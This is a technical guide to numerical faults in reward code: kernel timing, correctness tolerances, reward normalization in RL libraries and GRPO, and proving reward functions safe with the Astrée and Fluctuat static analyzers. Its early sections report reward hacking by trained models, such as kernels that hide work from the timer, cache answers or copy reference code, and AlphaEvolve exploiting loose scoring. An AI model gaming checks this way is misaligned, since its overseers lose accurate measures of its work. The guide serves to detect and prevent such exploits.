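A reward can contain a near-zero denominator that doesn't appear in the task formula. Rewards for fast code divide by a measured time, and training libraries divide rewards by a standard deviation after the reward function has returned. Rewards for numerical answers instead depend on an error tolerance in the checking code that the formula doesn't show. A reviewer therefore has to read the timing, checking and training code as well as the formula.

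### Running times

The usual reward for training a language model to write faster GPU programs, or kernels, is the speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new kernel. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 5, the speedup is 2.

The main processor normally adds the kernel to a queue, called a stream, and moves on without waiting for the GPU to finish. If the timing code reads the clock at this point, it measures only the launch. With a launch of 10 microseconds and a baseline of 10 milliseconds, the measured speedup is 1,000, however slow the kernel is. The timing code has to synchronize, or wait for the GPU to finish, before it reads the clock.

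A timer has to wait for every stream the kernel can use. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench, which has 250 tasks with reference programs in PyTorch. KernelBench timed only the main stream, and 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8 percent) ran work on additional streams, where the timer missed it. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If that figure is an average and the other 168 programs averaged about threefold, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold.

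The fix made the main stream wait for all the others before the clock stopped. In the final results, the average speedup was 3.12×, the median 1.42× and the highest 120×. A reviewer can't recognise a false speedup by its size alone, because some large speedups have a sound explanation. For one task, multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix, the model replaced a full matrix multiplication with element-by-element products, which were 64 times faster.

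Sometimes the timer is accurate but the work happens outside the timed period. Li and colleagues describe programs that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it. They fixed this by requiring an ordinary array with allocated memory before the timer stops. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, describes a program that did its work once, while the system recorded it for later replay. The replays were empty and took almost no time, but the correct answer was still in memory. Other programs stored their answers and returned them during timing. *SOL-ExecBench* runs several correctness trials on random inputs and clears the GPU's cache before every timed run. A reviewer could also have the timing code overwrite the output with NaN before a timed run and check afterwards that the right answer has replaced it.

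Random timing errors need a different treatment. Suppose a kernel is exactly as fast as the reference, at 10 milliseconds, but one of ten runs gives a false reading of 10 microseconds. The average of the ten speedups is 100.9, while their median is 1. During training, Li and colleagues ran the two programs repeatedly for 30 minutes per candidate, divided the speedups into seven groups, averaged each group and used the median of the averages. If the speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous maximum, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU and accepted the speedup only if the two results differed by less than 10 percent. These checks would not detect the fault with additional streams, because it gives the same wrong time on every run and every GPU.

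A minimum possible run time sets a lower bound on the denominator of the speedup. If a kernel has to move 1 gigabyte of data through memory that carries 2,000 gigabytes per second, it needs at least 0.5 milliseconds, so a reading of 10 microseconds is a failed measurement. With a reference time of 10 milliseconds, the highest possible speedup is 20. The estimate should count only the inputs and outputs that the task requires, because a better method may skip much of the reference program's work. It also assumes that the data isn't already in the cache.

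The reward formula can limit the damage from remaining errors. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives a kernel 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for a correct answer and up to 1.5 for speed. For a speedup s, the speed reward is min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5). The table compares this formula with simpler ones for a reference time of 10 milliseconds.

| Measured time | s | log₂ s | Capped formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ms | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
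| 5 ms | 2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2.5 ms | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 µs | 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0 | infinity | infinity | 1.5 |

A timing error of 10 percent earns almost nothing, and an absurdly large one earns at most 1.5. But a real 64-fold speedup also earns no more than a fourfold one. The logarithm alone reduces a false speedup of 1,000 to 10, but still gives infinity for a measured time of zero.

The capped formula applies only when s is at least 1. Without this condition, the code would give the full 1.5 to a kernel four times slower than the reference, because log₂(1/4) is −2 and squaring removes the minus sign.

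Li and colleagues also limit the reward, but the speedup at which their limit applies varies. They subtract the mean reward, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. They chose 1.5 because a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but after this rescaling the limit is in standard deviations. The upper limit corresponds to a speedup of 1.5 when the mean speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, but to a speedup of 18 when the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 10.

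*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gives every correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup, with no cap, so a launch-only measurement that showed a 1,000-fold speedup would produce a reward of 1,000.3. The models it describes cheated differently, by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists similar tricks, including a kernel whose output the program ignores. If the reference code does the computation, the speedup stays near 1 and the reward doesn't spike. Better timing won't fix this, so the reviewer has to check the generated code. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) adds a milder failure it calls lazy optimization, where the kernel is correct but too trivial to save much time.

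### Tolerances

Two correct programs rarely give identical floating-point results, so a correctness check accepts small errors. The tolerance has to suit the size of the correct outputs. Suppose a kernel computes the softmax of 100,000 similar scores, and the check allows an error of 0.001 in each output. The correct outputs are about 0.00001, so a program that returns only zeros passes. That program also takes almost no time to run, so its measured speedup is very large.

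Li and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which some programs stored an answer under the memory address of its input and returned it whenever a new input had the same address. In a few cases, the old answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. They test each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the 5 used in earlier work too few. A reviewer can test the check by submitting zeros, the answer to a different input and an array of NaN, all of which it should reject. The reviewer should also measure the error relative to the typical size of the correct output.

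Mathematical searches are more likely to exploit a tolerance, because they are designed to find extreme cases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evolutionary search keeps those with the best scores. The paper describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Co-author Terence Tao gives degenerate solutions and overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions as examples, in a blog post that appears in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*.

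The clearest case was the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted. They scored a function f by finding the smallest value of the integral of f(x)f(x + t) for any shift t from 0 to 1, then dividing it by the square of the integral of |f|. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got what they call "impossibly high scores". They don't give the function or the scores.

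Poorly chosen sample points can make a denominator almost zero. The function sin²(100πx) has an integral of 0.5 between 0 and 1, but a program that samples it only at multiples of 0.01 gets zero at every point, apart from rounding, and estimates the integral as almost zero. If a score divides by this estimate and its numerator uses other sample points, the score is enormous.

Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, so the program could have rejected any higher score. Georgiev and colleagues say that next time they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, and the numerator is linear between shifts that are multiples of the step width. The program can therefore find the numerator's minimum by checking those shifts and the ends of the range, so an optimizer can't exploit the values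 between sample points.

Exact arithmetic also removes rounding. In another problem, the score depended on the last point where a function changes sign, and AlphaEvolve tried to bring that point closer to zero. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used rational arithmetic, in which every number is an exact fraction.

For example, the polynomial x² − 100x + 2500 − 10⁻¹³ is negative only within about 0.0000003 of x = 50. In binary64, 2500 − 10⁻¹³ rounds to 2500, leaving (x − 50)², which is never negative. A checker that uses the rounded polynomial would miss the sign change and accept a false improvement. With fractions, the value at x = 50 is exactly −10⁻¹³. For a related problem about packing spheres, Georgiev and colleagues had to use extra precision and rational arithmetic in the checker. Another option is interval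 arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every result.

Exact checking is slow because the fractions grow longer with every operation. A practical compromise is to search with the fast checker and run the exact one on every new best result before the search builds on it. If the exact check runs only at the end, the search may have spent most of its time refining a result that the exact check rejects.

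A tolerance can also be part of a proof. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues placed spheres of radius 1 around a central one, calculated each overlap as 2 − d, where d is the distance between two centres, and minimised the sum. A total below about 10⁻²⁰ proved that an exact solution existed nearby. Binary64 can't establish this, because its numbers just below 2 are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computed overlap is either zero or far above the threshold. Rounding in d can also make a real overlap come out as zero.

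Whole-number coordinates avoid the tolerance. If no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is from the origin, spheres in those directions fit around the central one. In three dimensions, the 12 points with one coordinate of 0 and two of ±1 all have a squared length of 2, and the smallest squared distance between them is also 2, so 12 spheres fit.

The tolerance also has to be smaller than the claimed improvement. For a problem posed by Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. An error of 0.00001 in the score would be more than three times that improvement.

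Scoring code sometimes subtracts a penalty for breaking a rule instead of rejecting the answer. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore such a rule if breaking it gives a higher score, and recommends a much larger penalty. If each unit of overlap between two spheres raises the score by 5, a penalty of 3 per unit still leaves a gain of 2, but a penalty of 10 lowers the score by 5. If the penalty applies only above a tolerance, overlap below the tolerance still raises the score, however large the penalty is. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses circle packing as an example and suggests an optional small penalty for numerical instability. That penalty would be too small if the instability itself could produce a large score. For a final result, it is safer to reject any answer that breaks a rule.

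The program can enforce some rules by correcting the answer before scoring it. In one problem about polynomials, all the roots had to lie within distance 1 of the origin. The scoring code moved any root that lay outside this disc to its edge and scored the corrected polynomial, so placing a root slightly outside gained nothing.

### Running normalization

Training libraries often rescale rewards so that the same settings work for tasks with large and small rewards. VecNormalize, in Stable-Baselines3, keeps a running total R for each simulation. At every step, by default, it multiplies R by 0.99, adds the new reward, and updates the variance of R. It then divides the reward by √(variance of R + 10⁻⁸) and clips the result to between −10 and 10.

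A long stretch of zero rewards, common in tasks that reward only success, makes this variance very small. The running statistics start with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a count of 0.0001, as in Gymnasium, so their sum of squared deviations starts at 0.0001, and zero rewards don't change it. If the first non-zero reward r arrives after 10,000 steps in a single simulation, the sum rises to about 0.0001 + r² and the variance is about (0.0001 + r²)/10,000.

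| First non-zero reward | Rescaled | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After N zeros, any first reward well above 0.01 becomes about √N before clipping. Clipping prevents a spike but removes most of the remaining differences between rewards. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, and a small drift in the simulated contacts gives 0.001. If the drift comes first, the learner receives 7.1 for it, almost three quarters of what it would have received for a first success.

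A constant nonzero reward doesn't have this effect in ordinary episodes. With a reward of 1 per step, R climbs from 1 toward 100 in each episode and then starts again. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of R is about 20.

The limit on how much normalization can multiply a reward depends on the constant's position as well as its size. A constant of 10⁻⁸ limits the factor to 10,000 inside the square root, but would allow 100 million if added to the standard deviation outside the root. NVIDIA's *protomotions.agents.utils.normalization module* documents a reward normalizer with a constant of 10⁻⁵ and no clip by default. That constant would allow a factor of about 316 inside the root and 100,000 outside it. lagom, a smaller library, leaves the first reward unscaled because dividing it would make it too large.

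Clipping the output doesn't protect the running statistics, which use the raw rewards. Suppose that after 10,000 ordinary steps a spike of 1,000,000 occurs on the last step of an episode. The standard deviation rises to about 10,000, so the spike is normalized to about 100 and then clipped to 10, while an ordinary reward of 1 becomes about 0.0001. Even after a million steps, a reward of 1 is normalized to only about 0.001. A single NaN is worse, because it makes the mean and variance NaN for the rest of the run. The program should therefore reject failed steps and apply any ceiling before it updates the statistics.

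### Group normalization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Normalizing rewards within a group limits the advantage that a finite spike can produce. In a group of n answers, the advantages add up to 0 and their squares add up to n, if the standard deviation is the population version, which divides by n. If one advantage is z, the other n − 1 must add up to −z, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives z²/(n − 1). So z² + z²/(n − 1) can't exceed n, and z can't exceed √(n − 1).

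The limit is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 3.87 for a group of 16. If the program uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, the limit is (n − 1)/√n, or 2.47 for a group of 8. Adding a constant to the denominator only lowers these limits.

However, the limit doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Among seven zeros, a reward of 1 gets the same advantage as a reward of 1,000,000, which is 2.65. Baronio and colleagues saw this effect in early experiments with weaker models. When a model couldn't write correct kernels, the copied programs were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and normalization reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 16, a copied program with the only positive reward gets an advantage of 3.87.

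In their final method, the model revises each kernel over four turns, and each turn receives its own score plus the later scores, multiplied by 0.4 for each turn of distance. A false score of 1,000 on the fourth turn therefore adds 400 to the third, 160 to the second and 64 to the first. With 16 attempts and zeros everywhere else, normalizing over all 64 turns gives the fourth turn an advantage of about 7.3 and the third, second and first turns about 2.8, 1.0 and 0.3. Training would then reinforce the three earlier turns, even though they had nothing to do with the timing fault.

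Dividing by a tiny standard deviation can also turn rounding noise into a training signal. Suppose eight answers deserve the same reward of about 0.7, but the program added up the parts of each reward in different orders, and four of the binary32 results are one ulp higher. The ulp here is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so each reward is 3 × 10⁻⁸ from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the program normalizes in binary64 and adds 10⁻⁸ to the standard deviation, the advantages are about ±0.75. Four correct and four wrong answers would get ±1, so the noise affects training almost as much as a real difference would. Adding 10⁻⁴ instead reduces the advantages from noise to about ±0.0003.

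In binary32, rounding can give identical rewards a nonzero advantage. A program that adds 0.7 eight times, one at a time, and divides by 8 gets a mean one ulp too low, so every reward appears to be above average. If the program computes the standard deviation from that mean and adds 10⁻⁸ to it, all eight answers get an advantage of about +0.86. Calculating in binary64 gives advantages of exactly zero.

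Published formulas often omit the constant added to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives the formula without it, as do Li and colleagues and Baronio and colleagues. A reviewer therefore has to find the constant in the code of the installed version.

Some libraries handle groups with identical rewards separately. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a function that skips the division when the standard deviation is zero, and a sampling method that selects prompts with a non-zero standard deviation. A standard deviation of 3 × 10⁻⁸ caused by rounding passes both tests because it isn't zero, and the sampling method could select such a group over one with exactly equal rewards. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* has an optional threshold for the standard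 deviation, which can exclude groups with nearly equal rewards if someone sets it above the rounding error.

Another approach, described in Swift's *REINFORCE++*, subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the results across the whole batch. A group that differs only by rounding gets advantages close to zero, as long as other groups contain real differences. But a spike can do more damage than it would with separate normalization, where it affects only its own group. In a batch of 128 groups of eight, a single spike of 1,000,000 gets an advantage of about 30 and raises the shared standard deviation to about 29,000, so real differences in the other 127 groups almost disappear.

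Hugging Face also lets users turn off the division with `scale_rewards=False`. This stops small reward differences from growing, but the size of an update then depends directly on the size of the reward, so the reward needs an upper limit.

A short test can show which of these problems a library has. The reviewer runs three groups through the installed code, in the number format used in training: eight equal rewards of 0.7, the same group with half the values one ulp higher, and seven zeros with one reward of 1,000,000. The first two groups should give advantages close to zero, and the third shows how large an advantage a spike can still produce.

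## Proving that overflow and division by zero cannot happen, with Astrée

Tests on chosen inputs can miss a fault-causing input that an optimizer later finds. Astrée examines source code without running it, so it can cover every input within stated ranges. If it reports no possible fault, no input in those ranges can make the code overflow, divide by zero or create a NaN.

Researchers at École Normale Supérieure began writing Astrée in November 2001 for control software, such as the programs that steer airliners, and the company AbsInt has offered it since December 2009 (École Normale Supérieure, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*). *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes these programs as endless loops that read inputs, compute outputs and wait for the next clock tick. A reinforcement learning environment has a similar structure,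 since it runs the same physics and reward code at every step.

### What Astrée takes in and reports

Astrée takes C code, the name of the function where execution starts, and a range for each input. For a reward function, the inputs are the parts of the simulated state that it reads, such as positions and speeds. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) explains that an input without a stated range can have any value of its type, including infinity and NaN. Nearly every calculation with such an input produces a warning.

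The code also has to be complete, so the user writes a stub for any library function that comes without source code. A stub is a short stand-in that states what the function accepts and returns. For acos, Bertrane and colleagues give a stub that checks that the argument is between −1 and 1 and declares that the result is between 0 and 3.2. With this stub, Astrée reports a possible error if an angle reward calls acos on a value that rounding could push just above 1 and the code doesn't limit the value first.

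Astrée reports each possible fault as an alarm, which gives the line, the chain of function calls that led there and the range of values that triggered it. It raises an alarm for any arithmetic operation that could use or create an infinity or a NaN, which covers overflow, division by zero and invalid operations. Astrée also checks integer overflow, array indices and pointers.

An alarm means only that Astrée couldn't rule the fault out. No analyzer can decide correctly for every program whether it will fail, so one that always finishes and never misses a fault must sometimes raise false alarms. In an example from Bertrane and colleagues, the code divides by a whole number x only if 7y² − 1 = x². No whole numbers satisfy this equation, so the division never runs. Astrée computes only that x is between −32,766 and 32,766, so it warns of a division by zero.

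Astrée continues its analysis after an alarm. After an overflow, it normally assumes the result could be any value of its type, so later lines that use the result may raise alarms too. After some other faults, it analyzes only the executions in which the fault didn't occur. Blanchet and colleagues found that many false alarms often had one cause, and that a single improvement to the analyzer typically removed dozens or even hundreds of them. A reviewer should therefore start with the alarm that comes earliest in the execution, and run the analysis again after each repair.

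### Intervals

The basic method replaces each number with an interval, written [lowest, highest], that contains every value the variable can have at that point in the program. The rules for arithmetic follow from the extreme cases:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- 1/[c, d] = [1/d, 1/c], if [c, d] doesn't contain zero

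If the divisor's interval contains zero, Astrée raises an alarm. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, at the precision the program uses, so the interval contains the program's result in any rounding mode. (Measuring how large the rounding error is requires a different tool, Fluctuat.)

A test in the code narrows an interval. If d is in [0, 2] and the code replaces any value below 0.01 with 0.01, then d is in [0.01, 2] afterwards and 1/d is at most 100. Where two branches meet again, plain interval analysis keeps the smallest interval that covers both, which can include values that neither branch produces. If x is in [−1, −0.5] after one branch and in [0.5, 1] after the other, the combined interval is [−1, 1]. It contains 0, so the analysis raises a false alarm for 1/x.

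Loops need an extra method, because the analyzer can't follow millions of steps one at a time. Consider a running total of the kind that reward normalization uses, R = 0.99R + r, which starts at 0 and adds a reward r in [−2, 2] at each step. Astrée tries a series of increasing limits and checks whether one more step could exceed them. With limits that grow tenfold, the check goes like this:

| Trial limit on the size of R | Largest size after one more step | Does the limit hold? |
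|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9 | No |
| 100 | 101 | No |
| 1,000 | 992 | Yes |

If R is within ±1,000 before a step, it is still within ±1,000 afterwards, so this limit holds however long the loop runs. The true limit is 200, but the looser one is enough to rule out overflow. An analyzer with no intermediate limits to try would set the limit straight to infinity and raise a false alarm.

A plain sum can grow without limit if the program runs forever. Blanchet and colleagues had this problem with event counters, and solved it by relating each counter to the number of clock ticks and setting a maximum running time for the program. A counter that starts at 0 and rises by at most 1 per step can't exceed 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

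### A reward term worked by hand

Suppose a robot gripper has to reach an object. The offsets dx and dy between them are both in [−2, 2], the gap g is √(dx² + dy²), and the reward is 1/(g + 0.01). In C, a programmer would usually write dx² as `dx*dx`. The table shows what happens when the analyzer treats this as a product of two unrelated numbers and when it recognises the square.

| Expression | Unrelated factors | Recognised square |
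|---|---|---|
| dx | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| dx·dx | [−4, 4] | [0, 4] |
| dx·dx + dy·dy | [−8, 8] | [0, 8] |
| g | False alarm | [0, 2.83] |
| g + 0.01 | Depends on what follows the alarm | [0.01, 2.84] |
| Reward | Depends on what follows the alarm | [0.35, 100] |

If the analyzer treats the two factors as unrelated, it allows dx = 2 in one and dx = −2 in the other, which gives −4. The sum can then be negative, so the square root raises a false alarm. If the analysis continues with only the valid part of the range, [0, 8], it produces the same reward as in the right-hand column. If it instead allows the root to return any value, g + 0.01 could be zero, and the division raises a second false alarm.

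To judge an alarm, the reviewer looks for inputs that cause the fault. None exist here, because a floating-point number multiplied by itself is never negative, and neither is the sum of two such products.

According to Bertrane and colleagues, Astrée replaces one factor of a product of two variables with its interval. Applied to dx·dx, this gives [−2, 2] × dx, which still ranges over [−4, 4]. The surest way to find out how an installed version treats squares is to run it on these few lines. If it raises the alarm, a small change to the code removes it:

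1. If dx is negative, replace it with −dx. Both branches then have dx in [0, 2].
2. Multiply dx by itself. The product of [0, 2] and [0, 2] is [0, 4].
3. Do the same for dy. The sum is in [0, 8], and the root is safe.

The change doesn't affect the reward. A user can instead declare as a known fact that the sum is at least zero, as the acos stub does for its result. This is quicker, but the proof then depends on the user being right.

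The reward 1/(x + 0.01), with x in [−1, 1], also raises an alarm, and this one is real. The divisor's range, [−0.99, 1.01], contains zero, and in binary64 the divisor is exactly zero when x = −0.01. The safer form 1/(|x| + 0.01) raises no alarm because its divisor is in [0.01, 1.01].

If x is a binary32 number but 0.01 is in binary64, the division by zero cannot happen, because no x cancels 0.01 exactly. The closest x leaves a divisor of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The alarm for division by zero is then technically false, but the reward can still reach about 4.5 billion. A reviewer should check how close to zero a divisor can come before dismissing an alarm about it.

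A test for exact zero prevents division by zero but not overflow. In `if (x != 0) r = 1/x;`, the smallest positive binary64 value of x is about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴, and its reciprocal overflows. An overflow alarm on this line would be correct.

Even when Astrée raises no alarms, the range it computes can be much wider than the real one. The formula x/(x² + 0.0001) stays between −50 and 50. For x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic that treats x² as non-negative divides [−1, 1] by [0.0001, 1.0001] and gets [−10,000, 10,000], because it combines the largest numerator with the smallest denominator. Shorter input intervals give tighter results. For x between 0.009 and 0.01, the same calculation gives at most about 55.

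### Why Astrée uses more than intervals

Intervals don't record the relationships between variables, which causes many false alarms. Astrée therefore combines intervals with dozens of other abstract domains, which are ways of describing a set of possible values. The table gives four cases from Blanchet et al. and Bertrane et al.

| Code | Intervals alone | With another domain |
|---|---|---|
| x − 0.2x, with x in [0, 1] | [−0.2, 1] | [0, 0.8] |
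| An output that follows an input in [−128, 128] by at most 16 per step | No finite limit | About ±144 |
| A smoothing filter with inputs in [−10, 10] | No finite limit | About ±14.17 |
| A flag b for x ≥ 6, then 10/(x − 4) only if b is true | Divisor may be zero | Divisor at least 2 |

Astrée simplifies x − 0.2x to 0.8x, with an allowance for rounding, before it computes the interval. Suppose a reward function divides by x − 0.2x + 0.1, where x is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic alone would put the divisor in [−0.1, 1.1] and raise a false alarm for division by zero. The simplified expression gives [0.1, 0.9], which excludes zero.

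The second case is a rate limiter, which keeps a command from changing too quickly. The code checks whether the input is too far from the previous output, and if so moves the output by the permitted amount toward it. Intervals don't record that the output moves toward the input, so their upper limit grows by 16 at every step. The octagon domain stores limits on the sum and difference of two variables, which is enough to show that the output stays bounded. (Its name comes from the shape of the region that such limits enclose in two dimensions.)

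The computation an octagon requires grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée uses many small groups of variables instead of one large one. In an avionics program of 808,800 lines, it used 23,255 groups with an average of three variables each.

The filter computes its next output as 1.5 times the last output minus 0.7 times the one before, plus terms for the inputs. An analyzer that records only that both earlier outputs are within ±M has to allow for 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M, so its bound more than doubles at each step. The two terms partly cancel over time, and successive pairs of outputs stay inside an ellipse. The digital-filter domain finds an ellipse that holds for every step. Robot code often smooths sensor readings with such filters, and an analyzer that tracks only ranges has the same difficulty bounding a reward that reads the smoothed value.

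Astrée keeps separate intervals for when a flag is true and when it is false. It can also delay merging the results from different paths through the code, which helps when a reward interpolates between table entries. In an example from Bertrane and colleagues, the table has breakpoints at 0, 1, 8, 10 and 15, and the code divides by the distance between two neighbouring breakpoints. The upper breakpoint is in [1, 15] and the lower one in [0, 10], so subtracting the intervals gives [−9, 15], which includes zero and causes a false alarm. If Astrée analyses each pair of neighbours separately, the differences are 1, 7, 2 and 5.

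Some space software uses quaternions, and Astrée has a domain that tracks their length. Code that normalizes a quaternion divides by this length. In the example from Bertrane and colleagues, the code returns a fixed rotation if the length is below 0.001, so it never divides by a number smaller than that. The same guard works in reward code for robot hands.

### Results on aircraft software

The main evidence that this approach works on large programs comes from Airbus. Blanchet and colleagues analysed a program of 132,000 lines of C with about 10,000 global and static variables. They started with software that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that they could assume any alarms were false. Their earlier analyzer raised 1,200 alarms on the main program. Adding octagons, the filter domain and other refinements reduced these to 11, and to 3 in some versions of the program.

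The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes and 550 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC. On a 75,000-line version, only 400 of 2,600 octagons had improved the result, and the analyzer could reuse the list of useful octagons in later runs. Keeping only those octagons cut the largest analysis to 40 minutes and 150 megabytes.

According to École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, with no false alarms. The analysis covered 132,000 lines and took 1 hour 20 minutes. Its developers then extended the tool for the A380. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports an analysis of that aircraft's flight-control code in 14 hours without false alarms.

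AbsInt lists a 2008 proof for a C version of the automatic docking software of the Jules Verne spacecraft, which carried supplies to the International Space Station. Bertrane and colleagues describe the analyzed code more narrowly, as the software's monitoring and safing unit.

Blanchet and colleagues estimate that if 5 percent of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, ruling them out by hand would take several person-years. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write that even the few false alarms Astrée first produces must be reduced to zero, for safety and industrial reasons.

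These results show that Astrée can be precise on the kind of software its developers adapted it to, but they are weaker evidence about other code. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) explains that the developers kept adding and refining domains until every false alarm on Airbus's control programs was gone, and that Astrée can't analyse most C programs precisely and efficiently. *INS*, from the French research funding agency ANR, describes AstréeA, an extension for concurrent programs. After four years of work, AstréeA could analyse an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines, but still with many alarms.

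Because the chosen program had a clean ten-year record, the fall from 1,200 alarms to 11 measures how well the developers removed false alarms rather than the number of real faults found. The guarantee against missed faults comes from the mathematics of the method.

None of these results concerns a reward function or a physics engine. A 50-line reward function is the more promising target, because one person can examine every alarm Astrée raises and rewrite the line that caused it. The same work could take months for a large physics engine.

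### The current version

AbsInt still develops Astrée, and its factsheet for release 25.04i, *Astrée for C/C++* (2025), lists support for C up to the 2018 standard and C++ up to the 2017 standard. AbsInt's earlier *Astrée and RuleChecker release 23.04* announced support for C++20, which the factsheet doesn't list, so a team with C++20 code should ask the company. AbsInt says that C++ support dates from 2020 and has the same restrictions as C support, because the tool is meant for safety-critical embedded software. The research papers describe a C subset without recursion, and the 2012 paper also excludes dynamic memory allocation.

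According to AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 24.10*, Astrée now uses the ranges of an octagon's variables instead of infinity when the octagon doesn't stabilize in a loop, which makes the analysis more precise. The factsheet also lists integration with MATLAB and with dSPACE's TargetLink, which generates C code from control models. It lists neither Python nor a GPU language, so most reward code must first be translated into C or C++.

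### What zero alarms means

If Astrée finishes without alarms, none of the faults it checks for can occur with any inputs in the stated ranges. In the reaching task, the proof covers every pair of finite dx and dy from −2 to 2, including pairs that random tests would almost never produce. The proof doesn't cover a NaN from the simulator, or a robot that a physics error throws 1,000 metres away. The environment has to check for such states before it calls the reward function.

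The proof also depends on the stubs, any facts the user declared and the assumptions about the machine. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* warns that if the analyzer's model of floating-point arithmetic doesn't match the language or the platform, the whole analysis may be unsound, meaning it could miss faults. Blanchet and colleagues, for example, rely on IEEE 754 arithmetic and say that the compiler shouldn't merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation if that could change the result. The reviewer should therefore compare the analysis settings with the compiler options used for training.

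Astrée can raise no alarms on code that still produces extreme rewards. For example, with x in [−1, 1], the reward 1/(|x| + 10⁻³⁰) never divides by zero, and its maximum of about 10³⁰ is finite in both binary32 and binary64. A single reward of that size would dominate a training run.

To catch this, the user adds an assertion, a condition that must hold at a given line. For the reaching task, the condition could be that the reward is at most 101. According to AbsInt, if Astrée reports no failure for an assertion, it has proved the condition. An alarm means that the reward may exceed the limit or that the range Astrée computed is too wide.

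The limit is best set slightly above the formula's ceiling, which is 100 in the reaching task. When the whole calculation is in binary32, a program that rounds to nearest gets exactly 100 at a gap of zero, but Astrée rounds the upper bound up to about 100.000008. An assertion that the reward is at most 100 would therefore raise a false alarm.

Assertions can also expose a reward that is correct only if the simulator works correctly. HalfCheetah's forward speed is the change in position divided by 0.05 seconds. If both positions can be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000 metres, the speed is in [−40,000, 40,000], and the division is safe. However, the false reward of 400 from a simulator reset is well within this range. If the code asserted that the speed is at most 20 metres per second, Astrée would report an alarm, because nothing in the formula limits how far the robot moves in one step.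 The alarm goes away once the code treats any change in position of more than 1 metre as a failed step.

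## Bounding rounding error and tracing it to a line, with Fluctuat

Code that never overflows or divides by zero can still return a wrong reward because rounding errors build up. Fluctuat calculates how far a program's result can be from the result of the same formulas in exact arithmetic, and how much each line contributes to the difference. A laboratory at CEA-LIST, a French research institute, has developed the tool since 2001, according to the institute's *FLUCTUAT*. The tool accepts C and Ada. Like Astrée, it analyses source code without running it and covers every input in the ranges the user states.

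Goubault and Putot's *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations* uses a short loop to show how large the difference between computed and exact values can get. Each step computes x₂ = 111 − (1130 − 3000/x₀)/x₁, then replaces x₀ with x₁ and x₁ with x₂. Starting from x₀ = 11/2 and x₁ = 61/11, the exact sequence approaches 6. The computed sequence eventually approaches 100 at any finite precision, because 61/11 has no exact binary form and the loop magnifies the rounding error. After 100 steps, Fluctuat gives a computed value of 100, an exact value just below 6 and an error of about 94. A test for NaN or extreme values would not catch this error. Fluctuat traces it mainly to the line that stores 61/11 and the formula in the loop.

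### How Fluctuat represents a number

For each variable, Fluctuat keeps three quantities:

- r, the value in exact arithmetic
- f, the value the program computes
- e = f − r, the error (some of the Fluctuat papers use the opposite sign)

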